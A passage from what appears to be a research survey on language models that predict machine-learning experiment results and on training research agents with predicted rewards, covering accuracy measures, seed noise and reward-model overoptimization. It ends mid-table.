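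The probability of winning also differs from expected quality. In Lee and colleagues' example, one program always scores 0.6, and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program wins slightly more often, but its average score is only 0.31. A trainer who used the probability of winning as the reward would favour the second program.

Lee and colleagues put ForeCritic into three search agents and tested them on ten tasks. In AIDE, it replaced every live run before the final submission, and the average time per task fell from 3,164 to 725 seconds. The average score was 0.599 instead of 0.600, but this average combines different metrics, and on three of the ten tasks a lower number is better. If the error on one of those tasks rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the average would go up by 0.02. Each task was also run only once, so the time saved is much better established than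 the quality of the solutions.

### Whether a predicted log adds evidence

ForeCritic's design rests on a theorem about what a predicted log can contribute. Let X be everything a judge can see: the task, the data report and both programs. Given X, program 1 has some true probability η₁ of winning and program 2 has probability η₂. The judge generates a predicted log from X, reads it and picks program 1 with probability π₁ or program 2 with probability π₂. Its accuracy on these programs is

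π₁η₁ + π₂η₂ ≤ max(η₁, η₂)

The formula multiplies the probabilities because, once X is fixed, the predicted log depends only on the model's randomness, which is independent of the real run's outcome. The result is a weighted average of η₁ and η₂, so it can't exceed the larger of them.

Suppose the available information gives program 1 a 70% chance of winning. A judge that always picks program 1 is right 70% of the time. A judge whose predicted logs lead it to pick program 1 only 80% of the time is right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. A bigger model or longer reasoning can bring the second judge's accuracy closer to 70%, but exceeding 70% requires new evidence, such as results from training the program on a small part of the data.

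Lee and colleagues also show that learning to predict the whole log can make a model choose the wrong program. In their example, each program produces eleven yes-or-no results. One shows whether the program succeeded, and the other ten can represent progress messages unrelated to success.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance of success | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of "yes" for each progress message | 0.1 | 0.9 |
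| Estimate from the whole log | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Estimate from the success result alone | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The model in this example is too simple to treat the eleven results differently. It has to use one probability of "yes" for all of them, and the value that best fits the log is their average:

(chance of success + 10 × chance for each message) / 11

This is (0.8 + 1) / 11 = 0.16 for program 1 and (0.3 + 9) / 11 = 0.85 for program 2. The model therefore always chooses program 2, which succeeds much less often. Even with a single progress message, the estimates would be 0.45 and 0.60, and the model would still choose program 2. It chooses program 1 if it learns only from the success result.

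A real language model can avoid this mistake because it can give different probabilities to different parts of a log. The risk is still real, since most of a log is irrelevant to the score and training rewards the model for predicting all of it. Ko and colleagues measured the effect by training a version of MLE-World without the log. In their test, learning the log did little harm to the predicted scores and made them available for more programs. When both versions predicted a score, the full version was within 10% of the real value 89.0% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the version without the log. The full version gave a score for 89.5% of the programs that had one, compared with 77.0% for the version without the log.

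### What a log is still good for

The theorem compares a judge with the best possible use of the same information, which no real model achieves. A model may get closer by reasoning about the run before it answers. Zheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 was right in 61.3% of pairs when it reasoned and 55.9% when it answered directly. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning improved the smaller Qwen3.5-9B by only 0.3 points. They gained about 25 points by training a model of the same size on real results.

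This is good evidence for training on real results but not for leaving out the log. MLE-World also learned from real runs, and Lee and colleagues didn't compare ForeCritic with a log-predicting model trained on real runs. A fair comparison would require training one model to predict logs and another to predict winners on the same runs.

The theorem also covers only the choice between finished programs. An agent must also repair and improve programs, and knowing that a program will lose doesn't show which line to change. Ko and colleagues tested whether predicted output helps with these tasks. They used 150 of their 153 starting points for revising and merging programs, and all 153 for choosing between them. The figures are again mean percentiles.

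| What the model does | Without output | With predicted output | With real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares four programs in pairs | 13.0 | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| Revises one program three times | 10.4 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Combines four programs into a new one | 14.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 |

Predicted output improved all three averages, but only the gain from combining programs is clearly larger than the noise. Much of that gain came from avoiding failures, since the share of valid submissions rose from 36.7% to 49.2%. Real output was no better than predicted output on any of the three averages, although the margins of error are wide. For revising, real output could plausibly be from 7 points worse to 6 points better.

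In full 12-hour searches, all five methods that used MLE-World averaged higher (47.1 to 52.1) than AIDE alone (45.4). AIDE had no access to the half million earlier runs that MLE-World learned from, so part of this lead may come from the extra data rather than from predicting logs.

### One command at a time

Ko, Zheng, Lee, Foster and their colleagues all tested their predictors in agents that searched for solutions without updating their weights. None of them used the predictions as rewards to train an agent, though Zheng and colleagues suggest doing so in future work.

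In *DSWorld*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) trained an agent on simulated results. A small neural network estimates whether each command the agent issues needs heavy computation. The system actually runs quick commands, such as inspecting a table. For slow ones, such as training a model, an 8-billion-parameter language model predicts the output and any errors. If a command expected to be quick takes too long, the system stops it and predicts the result instead.

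This division keeps the agent's knowledge of the data accurate, but a simulated command produces no files. If the system simulates training, there is no trained model, so a later command that uses the model can't run for real either, even if it needs little compute.

Errors can also accumulate across simulated stages. Lee and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, if the predicted probabilities at each stage are off by at most ε, the expected reward after H stages is off by at most H × ε, plus any error in scoring the final state. With ten stages and an error of 0.02 at each, the expected reward could be off by up to 0.2, before any scoring error. Running the quick commands for real leaves fewer stages in which errors can arise.

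DSWorld predicted whether a command would succeed with 95.0% accuracy and the type of error with 92.2% accuracy. But it picked the better program in only 51.8% of the 471 of Zheng and colleagues' pairs it was tested on, which is no better than guessing.

Yang and colleagues used DSWorld to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 105 tasks. They then tested the agent on 21 MLE-bench tasks and counted how often its solutions would have earned a medal in the original competition.

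| Where the training results came from | Tasks with a medal | Average number out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.8% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 as simulator | 1.6% | 0.3 |
| DSWorld | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| Real execution | 11.1% | 2.3 |

Training on DSWorld's results worked almost as well as training on real ones, while training with a general model as the simulator made the agent worse. The differences are only one or two medals, so they show only roughly how the methods compare. Since DSWorld can't distinguish good programs from better ones, the agent probably learned mostly to write code that runs and produces a valid submission.

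It is unclear how much training time DSWorld saved. Yang and colleagues state that it made training about 14 times faster than real execution, but their results table lists 335 minutes for real execution and 277 for DSWorld, which is only 1.2 times faster. Training with DeepSeek 3.2 as the simulator took 3,854 minutes, 14 times as long as with DSWorld. Either the table has two entries swapped or the speedup over real execution was small.

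The training also lasted only ten updates. That may be enough for an agent to learn to avoid crashes, but it leaves little time for the agent's proposals to drift towards programs that the simulator scores too highly.

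## How accurately language models predict experiment results

Several research groups have measured how accurately language models predict experiment results, without using the predictions to guide a search or train an agent. Their tests range from choosing between published ideas to forecasting the rest of a half-finished training run.

### The better of two published ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods from conference papers. Each pair came from a single paper that compared the two methods on at least three benchmarks. The model predicted which method won on more benchmarks, based on a description of each.

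GPT-4.1 got about 52% of the 1,585 test pairs of ideas right. It reached 77% after training on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and with a program that looked up related papers. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering gave only 48%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea with the pair shown in both orders. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, so the untrained model was probably a little better at predicting results than its score suggests.

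Papers usually report that their new method beats older ones, so a model could do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system was right 29 times, while a majority vote of five researchers was right 22 times. On 35 unpublished ideas, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. The samples are small, but these results suggest that 77% is too optimistic an estimate of accuracy on new research.

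### What records of earlier experiments add

Wang and colleagues asked language models to predict the size of the gain rather than pick a winner. They gathered 2,653 records of real experiments, which had taken 171,862 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The records come from nine environments, each with a fixed model, budget and evaluation. Six environments involve pretraining small language models, two involve further training on mathematics or code, and one involves how fast a finished model generates text.

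Claude Opus 5 received a description of the environment and the proposed change, then estimated the gain. In some tests its prompt also included records of earlier experiments, but its weights were not updated. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between predicted and measured gains. The two columns cover different sets of environments, so figures can be compared only within a column.

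| Predictor | Tests with records from the same environment | Tests with records from other environments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.506 | 0.628 |
| Median gain of the most similar past experiments | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.774 | 0.729 |

Both simple methods ranked experiments better on average than a language model without records when they used records from the same environment, but they did much worse with records from elsewhere. The second column covers only pretraining of small text models, so it doesn't show whether experience from pretraining helps predict, say, the results of reinforcement learning. The improvement from other environments' records was also uncertain in two of the five cases.

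Adding records improved predictions far more than increasing reasoning effort. In one pretraining environment, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding 320 records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.892. Among the 13 language models that Wang and colleagues compared in this environment, the weakest with records (0.638) slightly outperformed the strongest without them (0.621).

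Predictions based on similar past experiments can still get the direction of an effect wrong. One proposed change involved a variant of Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates). Similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments, so the method based on similar experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error on text. The result actually worsened by 0.036. The reference recipe in this environment already used Muon, so the change couldn't bring the usual benefit of switching to it. Claude Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the result would worsen by 0.035.

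A record therefore needs to include the experiment's starting recipe as well as the change and the gain. Across all test changes in that environment, the similar-experiments method had a correlation of −0.17. Claude Opus 5 improved from 0.57 to 0.71 with the same records.

### Average error, ranking and the best candidate

Studies of prediction use different measures of success, and a predictor can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose five experiments, A to E, have real gains of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each of the three predictors below does best on one measure.

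| Predicted gains of A to E | Average error | Spearman correlation | Regret when choosing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 1.32 | −1 | 4 |
| 5, 6, 7, 9, 8 | 5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0, 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions in the top row are close to the middle of the range, which keeps their errors small, but they rank the experiments in reverse order. Those in the middle row are far too optimistic, but their ranking is correct except that the two best experiments are swapped. Those in the bottom row put the best experiment first but the rest in the wrong order.

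A real predictor can also be more accurate overall yet choose worse candidates. In Wang and colleagues' test on text-generation speed, Claude Opus 5 with records had an average error of 1.3 tokens per second in predicting the gain, compared with 13.2 for the similar-experiments method. Its predictions also correlated better with the real results (0.88 versus 0.62). But when each method picked 3 of 16 candidates, the similar-experiments method had lower regret, at 1.6 tokens per second compared with 2.5.

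Finding the best of several candidates is also harder than choosing between two. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two programs 61.3% of the time and the best of five 31.1% of the time. Random guessing would pick the best of five 20% of the time.

The right accuracy measure depends on how the builder uses the predictions. A search that runs one candidate needs the best one ranked near the top, but the order of the rest doesn't matter. Reinforcement learning needs a good ranking of the whole group of candidates and roughly correct differences between their predicted scores.

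### The size and direction of a change

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the effects of small changes to working programs without seeing records of earlier experiments. Three language models proposed and implemented 288 changes for eight Kaggle tasks. Bansal and colleagues removed the failures, which left 269 results. Five models then read the current program, its score, the idea and the exact code change, and predicted the new score.

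| Predictor | R² | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and real changes. Unlike the R² used earlier for surrogates, it doesn't penalise predictions that are all too high by the same amount or too large by the same factor. If predictions and results follow a normal distribution, the idea a model ranks highest improves on the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does, on average. This fraction is 70% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

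Accuracy varied widely between the tasks in these averages. Claude Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, the model predicted that a tenfold increase in regularization, a penalty on large weights, would substantially lower the score. Instead, the score improved by almost as much as the model had predicted it would fall.

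Bansal and colleagues asked the proposing models for ideas, half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it through plausible changes. Roughly three quarters of the ideas had the requested effect, so someone who knew only the request could have predicted the direction about as well as GPT-6 Astra did, although the predictors didn't have this information. Including deliberately bad ideas also widens the range of outcomes, which makes it easier to tell ideas apart than it will be with an agent that always tries to improve its program.

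Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. The line fitted to predicted changes against real ones had a slope of 0.61 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.21 for Kimi K3, where 1 would mean that predictions grow as fast as real changes. But a slope below 1 doesn't show that a model's predictions are too small. If half of the variance in results came from the code and half from chance, a forecaster that perfectly predicted the code's contribution would have a slope of only 0.5, because chance often adds to the effect in the experiments with the largest real changes.

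A trainer who receives a prediction needs to know how large the real change will be on average, which the slope of real change against predicted change shows. This slope equals R² divided by the reported slope, which is 0.49/0.61 = 0.80 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.13/0.21 = 0.62 for Kimi K3. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1 unit, the real improvement averages about 0.8 units, so its predictions are slightly too large by this measure.

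### Guessing the previous score

Most experiments change a score only a little, so a model can look accurate by repeating the latest result. If a program scores 0.80 and most changes move the score by less than 0.01, a guess of 0.80 is usually within about 1% of the actual score. But this guess is the same for every proposal, like the task medians in Ko and colleagues' tests, so it can't be used to rank proposals.

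*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much models improve on this kind of guess. TasteVal tests how well language models plan experiments. The model describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent runs it on a single GPU. The prediction test used 1,173 experiments from 120 TasteVal runs on four tasks. The predictor saw the task, the new experiment's description and the run's earlier experiments with their scores.

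They divided each error by the average absolute change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If the earlier scores were 0.60, 0.64 and 0.62, the average change is 0.03, so a prediction that is off by 0.015 has a scaled error of 0.5. They capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few very large errors wouldn't dominate the average.

| Prediction | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| The run's last score | 0.608 |
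| The run's best score so far | 0.561 |
| Halfway from the last-score guess to the noise limit | 0.41 |
| Estimated noise limit | 0.211 |

The noise limit is the error that would remain even if a predictor knew every experiment's true average score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated it by running 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. The real limit is probably higher than their estimate, because the coding agent could also implement the same description in different ways.

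The best models have closed about half of the gap between the guess that repeats the last score and the noise limit, which puts their error near 0.41, about a third lower than that guess's error. Measured from the best-so-far guess, they have closed about 43% of the gap. Some of this improvement may come from estimating how much a typical next experiment changes the score, which wouldn't help rank several proposals for the same step.

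Jaffe and Sherburn fitted an S-shaped curve to the errors of models released since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of tasks or the shape of the curve.

The projected date may well be too late. In TasteVal's main test, the leading models' compute efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. If prediction has also begun to improve faster, a single smooth curve would not show it.

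Models can also plan experiments well without predicting scores precisely. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as the best human experts with less than half the compute. It could correct a wrong expectation after seeing the result, which an agent that trains only on predictions can't do.

### Forecasting a run that has already started

A predictor can be much more accurate if it sees the beginning of the run. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and showed forecasters the first 20% of each curve. The language models also read the settings, a description and parts of the code. They had to predict the curve at eight later points.

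Zhao and colleagues measured skill as the reduction in error compared with repeating the last visible value. A skill of 0 means no improvement, and 0.7 means 70% less error. The table compares Claude Opus 5 with LC-PFN, a small neural network that extends learning curves from the numbers alone.

| Type of run | Claude Opus 5 | LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
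| Runs shared by individual users and groups | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth pretraining curves, a language model predicts only slightly better than the simpler method. Its advantage is larger on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, and about a third of that advantage comes from reading the description and code. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the best on fine-tuning runs, had a skill of −0.15 on reward curves, worse than repeating the last value. Both methods lost much of their skill on the shared runs, largely because those logs contain fewer and noisier measurements.

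Related experiments improved predictions, as in Wang and colleagues' study. Adding the full curves of three similar runs to the prompt reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves by 39% when they came from a database of 1,726 runs, but by about 10% when the database held 17. Giving the models a sandbox and search tools multiplied the cost by 2 to 18 and changed skill by at most 0.11.

Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 small language models to test forecasts of a change that hadn't yet taken effect. In half of the runs, the code froze some of the model's weights after the visible part of the curve. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read about the change and correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right in 46% of pairs. All 36 pairs involved the same change, so a model could get a perfect score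 by recognising once that the change was harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated the damage well, predicting 0.098 compared with a measured 0.116.

Models were much less accurate at forecasting a whole research effort. Zhao and colleagues showed models the early part of an agent's best-score curve and asked them to predict the final score. For single agent runs, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 did better than a forecast that repeated the last score shown. Such a curve stays flat until the agent finds an improvement, and the models often predicted improvements that didn't happen.

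### Near-ties and random seeds

Because scores vary between seeds, even a perfect predictor can't match every recorded result. Suppose two recipes differ in true quality by d, and each is run once with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of s√2, and the better recipe wins with probability

Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is also the highest pairwise accuracy that a predictor can expect on such pairs.

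| True difference between the recipes | Highest expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half the noise (d = 0.5s) | 64% |
| Equal to the noise (d = s) | 76% |
| Twice the noise (d = 2s) | 92% |

Seed noise often reverses the result of a single-run comparison. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, measured this with HPOBench, a table of results from five seeds for each configuration of a small neural network. Among changes that altered average accuracy by at least half a percentage point, a single-seed comparison gave the right direction only 70% of the time. A predictor that always predicted the true direction would therefore disagree with 30% of those single-seed results.

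Foster and colleagues left near-ties out of their set of 1,000 program pairs for this reason. This removes pairs decided mostly by luck, but it also raises the reported accuracy. If half of the pairs differ by 0.5s and half by 2s, a perfect predictor scores 78% on all of them and 92% after the close pairs are removed.

Noise also limits how small the average error can be. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics environment, 21 repeats of the reference recipe had a standard deviation of 0.59 percentage points. If other recipes vary as much and the noise is normally distributed, a perfect predictor would still miss a single result by about 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.47 points on average. Claude Opus 5 missed by an average of 1.58 points without records and 0.91 with them, so the records removed more than half of the error above that 0.47-point minimum.

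Their selection results leave less room for improvement. Records from other environments reduced average regret from 0.0025 to 0.0012 bits per byte in their tests. The standard deviation between seeds was larger, at 0.003 to 0.006, so the "best" experiment in a pool may often have been one of several good experiments that got a lucky seed. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, and nobody knows how close their best R² of 0.49 is to the highest achievable value.

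### Why the studies give different answers

The reported figures are easier to compare as pairwise accuracies. If predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, a predictor orders a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A Spearman correlation ρ can be converted to r with r = 2 sin(πρ/6). These conversions are approximate because real results don't follow this distribution exactly.

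| Predictor | Reported figure | Approximate pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Kaggle changes | R² = 0.13 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Kaggle changes | R² = 0.49 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5, no records | Spearman 0.506 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5, records from the same environment | Spearman 0.774 | 79% |

Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5.5 received the same prompts about the same ideas, so the gap between them comes from the model. Claude Opus 5's improvement from 68% to 79% comes from the context, because the model and the experiments stayed the same. The causes are harder to separate across studies. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 61.5% on Zheng and colleagues' program pairs, well below Claude Opus 5.5's 75%. Both tests used Kaggle tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 is a newer model, its prompts included the current program's score, and some of the ideas it judged were meant to fail.

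The benefit of extra reasoning also varies. On the Kaggle changes, it raised Claude Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49 (a correlation of 0.59 to 0.70), a larger gain than Wang and colleagues found for Claude Opus 5. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a model can work through a short program line by line but can't derive the effect of a new optimizer that way. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 gained almost nothing from more reasoning on the same Kaggle changes, so the benefit also depends on the model.

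The studies also differ on whether using related experiments requires a language model. Wang and colleagues' simple methods failed when the records came from other environments. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a small curve-fitting network reached a skill of 0.82, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.80 with the same three related runs. The studies probably disagree because their tasks differed. Zhao and colleagues' forecasters could see the start of the curve, and the settings were easy to express as numbers. Wang and colleagues' predictors had to judge changes to code and training methods before anything had run, and the effect of such a change depends on the rest of the training recipe.

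## Training an agent on predicted results

Most outcome predictors help choose experiments for an agent whose weights stay fixed. LM2LM, a system by Lin and colleagues, instead uses predicted gains as rewards for reinforcement learning. The agent learns to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. It made more than 24,000 proposals during training, of which only 100 were run.

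### From a proposal to a reward

LM2LM uses three language models. Qwen3.8-27B, the agent in training, writes the proposals. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model whose weights stay fixed, predicts their gains. GPT-6-astra, also from OpenAI, writes the code when a proposal has to be tested in an actual experiment.

Each rollout starts from a task and up to eight earlier experiments on it. The task specifies a model family, a model size, an amount of training and a reference recipe. The agent proposes a set of changes to the recipe, such as a different optimizer or a lower final learning rate. GPT-6-sol then estimates the median gain to expect from a single run, given the recipe, its measured loss, the proposed changes and a list of real experiments with their gains. In tests by Wang and colleagues, giving a fixed model such records made its predictions much more accurate.

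Some tasks have much larger gains than others, so LM2LM divides each prediction by a scale τ for the task:

reward = predicted gain / τ, limited to the range from −6 to 6

The scale is the larger of the standard deviation of three runs of the reference recipe and 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation of recent predicted gains. The second number estimates the standard deviation of those gains without giving much weight to extreme values.

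A proposal that nobody could implement gets −6. One that repeats the reference recipe or an experiment in the history gets 1 less than the worst valid proposal in its group, because running it would produce no new information, however high its predicted gain. In the following invented group, τ is 0.005.

| Proposal | Predicted gain | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower final learning rate | +0.010 | 2 | +2.2 |
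| New optimizer | +0.050 | 6 (10 before the limit) | +6.2 |
| Narrower layers | −0.005 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Repeat of an earlier experiment | +0.010 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Impossible to implement | – | −6 | −5.8 |

If the prediction for the new optimizer is badly wrong, the limit reduces the damage, but training still reinforces that proposal the most. Valid proposals also receive a small bonus if few others in the group share their general idea, which discourages the agent from making eight versions of the same change. LM2LM does not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, so it avoids the reversed updates that Gupta found when dividing by it.

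### Predicted results in the agent's history

Lin and colleagues began with 100 real experiments on 40 training tasks, two or three per task. That is too few to give the agent many different histories to learn from. LM2LM therefore adds each batch of proposals to the pool of past experiments, with predicted gains in place of measured ones. Later rollouts can start from histories that include these predictions.

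GPT-6-sol's own list contains only real results, so its guesses never become evidence for its later predictions. But an overestimate can mislead the agent twice, first as a reward and again when it appears as a fact in a later history. Lin and colleagues don't describe correcting old entries when the predictor improves. They also didn't train an agent without the predicted histories, so it is unclear whether the histories help or harm.

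### The budget

The agent writes new proposals every 8 training steps, which makes 12 batches in 96 steps. Each batch has 8 proposals for each of 256 starting points, for a total of

12 × 256 × 8 = 24,576 proposals.

Lin and colleagues ran 200 experiments for real. They built the 100 initial experiments from a library of known techniques. The other 100 were the agent's own proposals, which they ran in groups of 31, 38 and 31 after steps 16, 40 and 64, adding the results to GPT-6-sol's list each time. This method, called *on-policy calibration*, gives the outcome predictor real results for some of the agent's current proposals.

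The 200 real runs took 13.8 GPU-hours each on average and cost about $39,200 in total. Running every proposal would have cost about $4.8 million. The predictions cost less than $900 in total, or three to four cents each.

### Results on held-out tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the trained agent on ten tasks that were not used in training. These tasks come from the same families as the training tasks but differ in model size or amount of training. They involve autoregressive models, the usual kind, which predict the next word, and diffusion models, which start from hidden words and fill them in over several steps. The agent made four proposals from each of 78 starting points, and the researchers ran every valid proposal as a real experiment.

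The table lists gains for autoregressive models in thousandths of a bit per byte, and gains for diffusion models in hundredths of a nat per token, a similar measure of prediction error.

| Source of the proposals | Autoregressive: average gain | Harmful proposals | Diffusion: average gain | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 real records | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
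| GPT-6-sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 real records | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| LM2LM agent | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

Training on predicted results improved the agent. Its average gain on autoregressive models is 7.3 times the standard deviation between runs of the reference recipe, which is too large to come from seed noise. Training the same model to imitate the 300 recorded proposals made it worse than no training (−12.19), and training it to imitate only the successful ones made it worse still (−22.95).

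The agent's lead over GPT-6-sol is less general than the averages suggest. Qwen3 models account for 79% of the agent's total gain but only 12 of the 60 autoregressive starting points. Without them, the agent's average gain is 4.42, compared with 3.09 for GPT-6-sol. The agent beat GPT-6-sol from 57% of the starting points and GPT-6-sol with records from 52%. On NanoChat, a family of small models designed to be cheap to train, the agent's proposals made the model slightly worse on average (−1.89), and GPT-6-sol with records beat the agent from all 17 starting points. The agent's gains on diffusion models are more even, averaging between 6.70 and 7.31 in each of the three families tested.

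Lin and colleagues also trained an agent without any Qwen3 experiments and tested it on Qwen3. Its average gain was 53.72, compared with 67.58 for the agent that had trained on Qwen3 and 21.63 for GPT-6-sol with records from other families. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to a new architecture. However, the Qwen3 tasks are fairly similar to the OLMo-3 tasks, which stayed in the training set, because both use the same training text and evaluation. In the main experiment, one optimizer change improved 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals that used it and all of the Qwen3 proposals that did. Much of the agent's success on Qwen3 could therefore come from a preference for that optimizer that it learned on OLMo-3.

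### What the saving is measured against

Generating the training data cost $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 for the 300 records in the comparison. Training the agent cost another $16,100, bringing the total to $56,100 and reducing the saving to only 6%. Neither total includes GPT-6-astra's work on the code.

The comparison with 300 records makes sense for diffusion models, where the records more than doubled GPT-6-sol's average gain. On autoregressive models, GPT-6-sol did slightly better without records, so the strongest competitor there needs no experiments. Whether LM2LM's higher gains justify the whole $56,100 then depends on how often someone uses the agent and how much a slightly better small model is worth.

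### Why training favours overestimates

Let r be a proposal's predicted reward and g its real reward on the same scale. For any proposal, g = r + (g − r). Averaging over everything the current agent might propose gives

average real reward = average predicted reward + average of (g − r)

Lin and colleagues call the last term the prediction bias. It is negative when the predictor is too optimistic. The equation holds for any predictor at any moment, but the bias can change as the agent changes. Training raises the predicted reward, which the agent can achieve by making better proposals or by making more of the proposals that the predictor overrates. The trainer can't tell these apart because training doesn't measure the bias.

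Selecting proposals by their predicted rewards produces a bias even when the prediction errors are purely random, as with lucky entries in a result table. Suppose the real rewards of eight proposals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor adds independent errors, also with a mean of 0.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Highest predicted reward, on average | Real reward of that proposal, on average |
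|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 0.64 |

A worse predictor makes the chosen proposal look better while its real quality falls. With normally distributed rewards and errors, the share of the predicted reward that is real equals

variance of real rewards / (variance of real rewards + variance of errors)

which is 1/2 in the middle row and 1/5 in the last. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula to describe one way in which optimizing an imperfect measure goes wrong. Under these assumptions the real reward still rises whenever the predicted reward does, only more slowly. Something else has to happen for it to fall.

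### Reward models for human preferences

Gao and colleagues studied the problem in chatbot training, where a reward model predicts which answers people will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained a language model to maximize the smaller models' scores. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the predicted score kept rising.

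The true score followed the formula

R = d × (α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's word probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the damage grows faster when β is larger. The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its derivative is zero, and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β). The best point to stop is therefore at 1/e, or about 37%, of the value of d at which all the improvement is lost.

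Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. A common safeguard is to penalize the model being trained for moving away from its starting version, but this did no better than stopping training early, and LM2LM does not use it.

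The formula also suggests why fresh data helps. Suppose the trainer replaces the reward model at regular intervals, so that each of k models guides a distance of d/k. The total is then

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β ln d) + β d ln k

The last term is the benefit of replacing the model. LM2LM has four stretches of training with different records, so k = 4. At the distance where the true score would peak with a single reward model, the formula gives a true score 1 + ln 4 ≈ 2.4 times as high. Gao and colleagues derived this from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it, so the figure is not a prediction for LM2LM. They also note that replacing the model doesn't reduce losses from random errors.

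The amount of data also limits the achievable true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that this limit grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, however hard the trainer optimizes. Going from 100 comparisons to 200 would raise it by only about 7%. The theory assumes that the comparisons are chosen without knowing which answers are good. On-policy calibration avoids this assumption because the agent's own progress determines which experiments to run.

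### Fixed and updated records

To measure the effect of calibration, Lin and colleagues trained a second agent whose predictor kept the original 100 records. They extended both training runs to 128 steps, adding a fourth calibration for LM2LM. During training, they regularly ran the agents' proposals on held-out autoregressive tasks.

One of their measures is the cosine similarity between predicted and real advantages, which is 1 if the two are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. They also counted wrongly reinforced proposals, which had a positive predicted advantage but a real reward below the group's average.

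| Measure | Fixed records, step 16 | Fixed records, step 128 | Updated records, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.61–0.69 |
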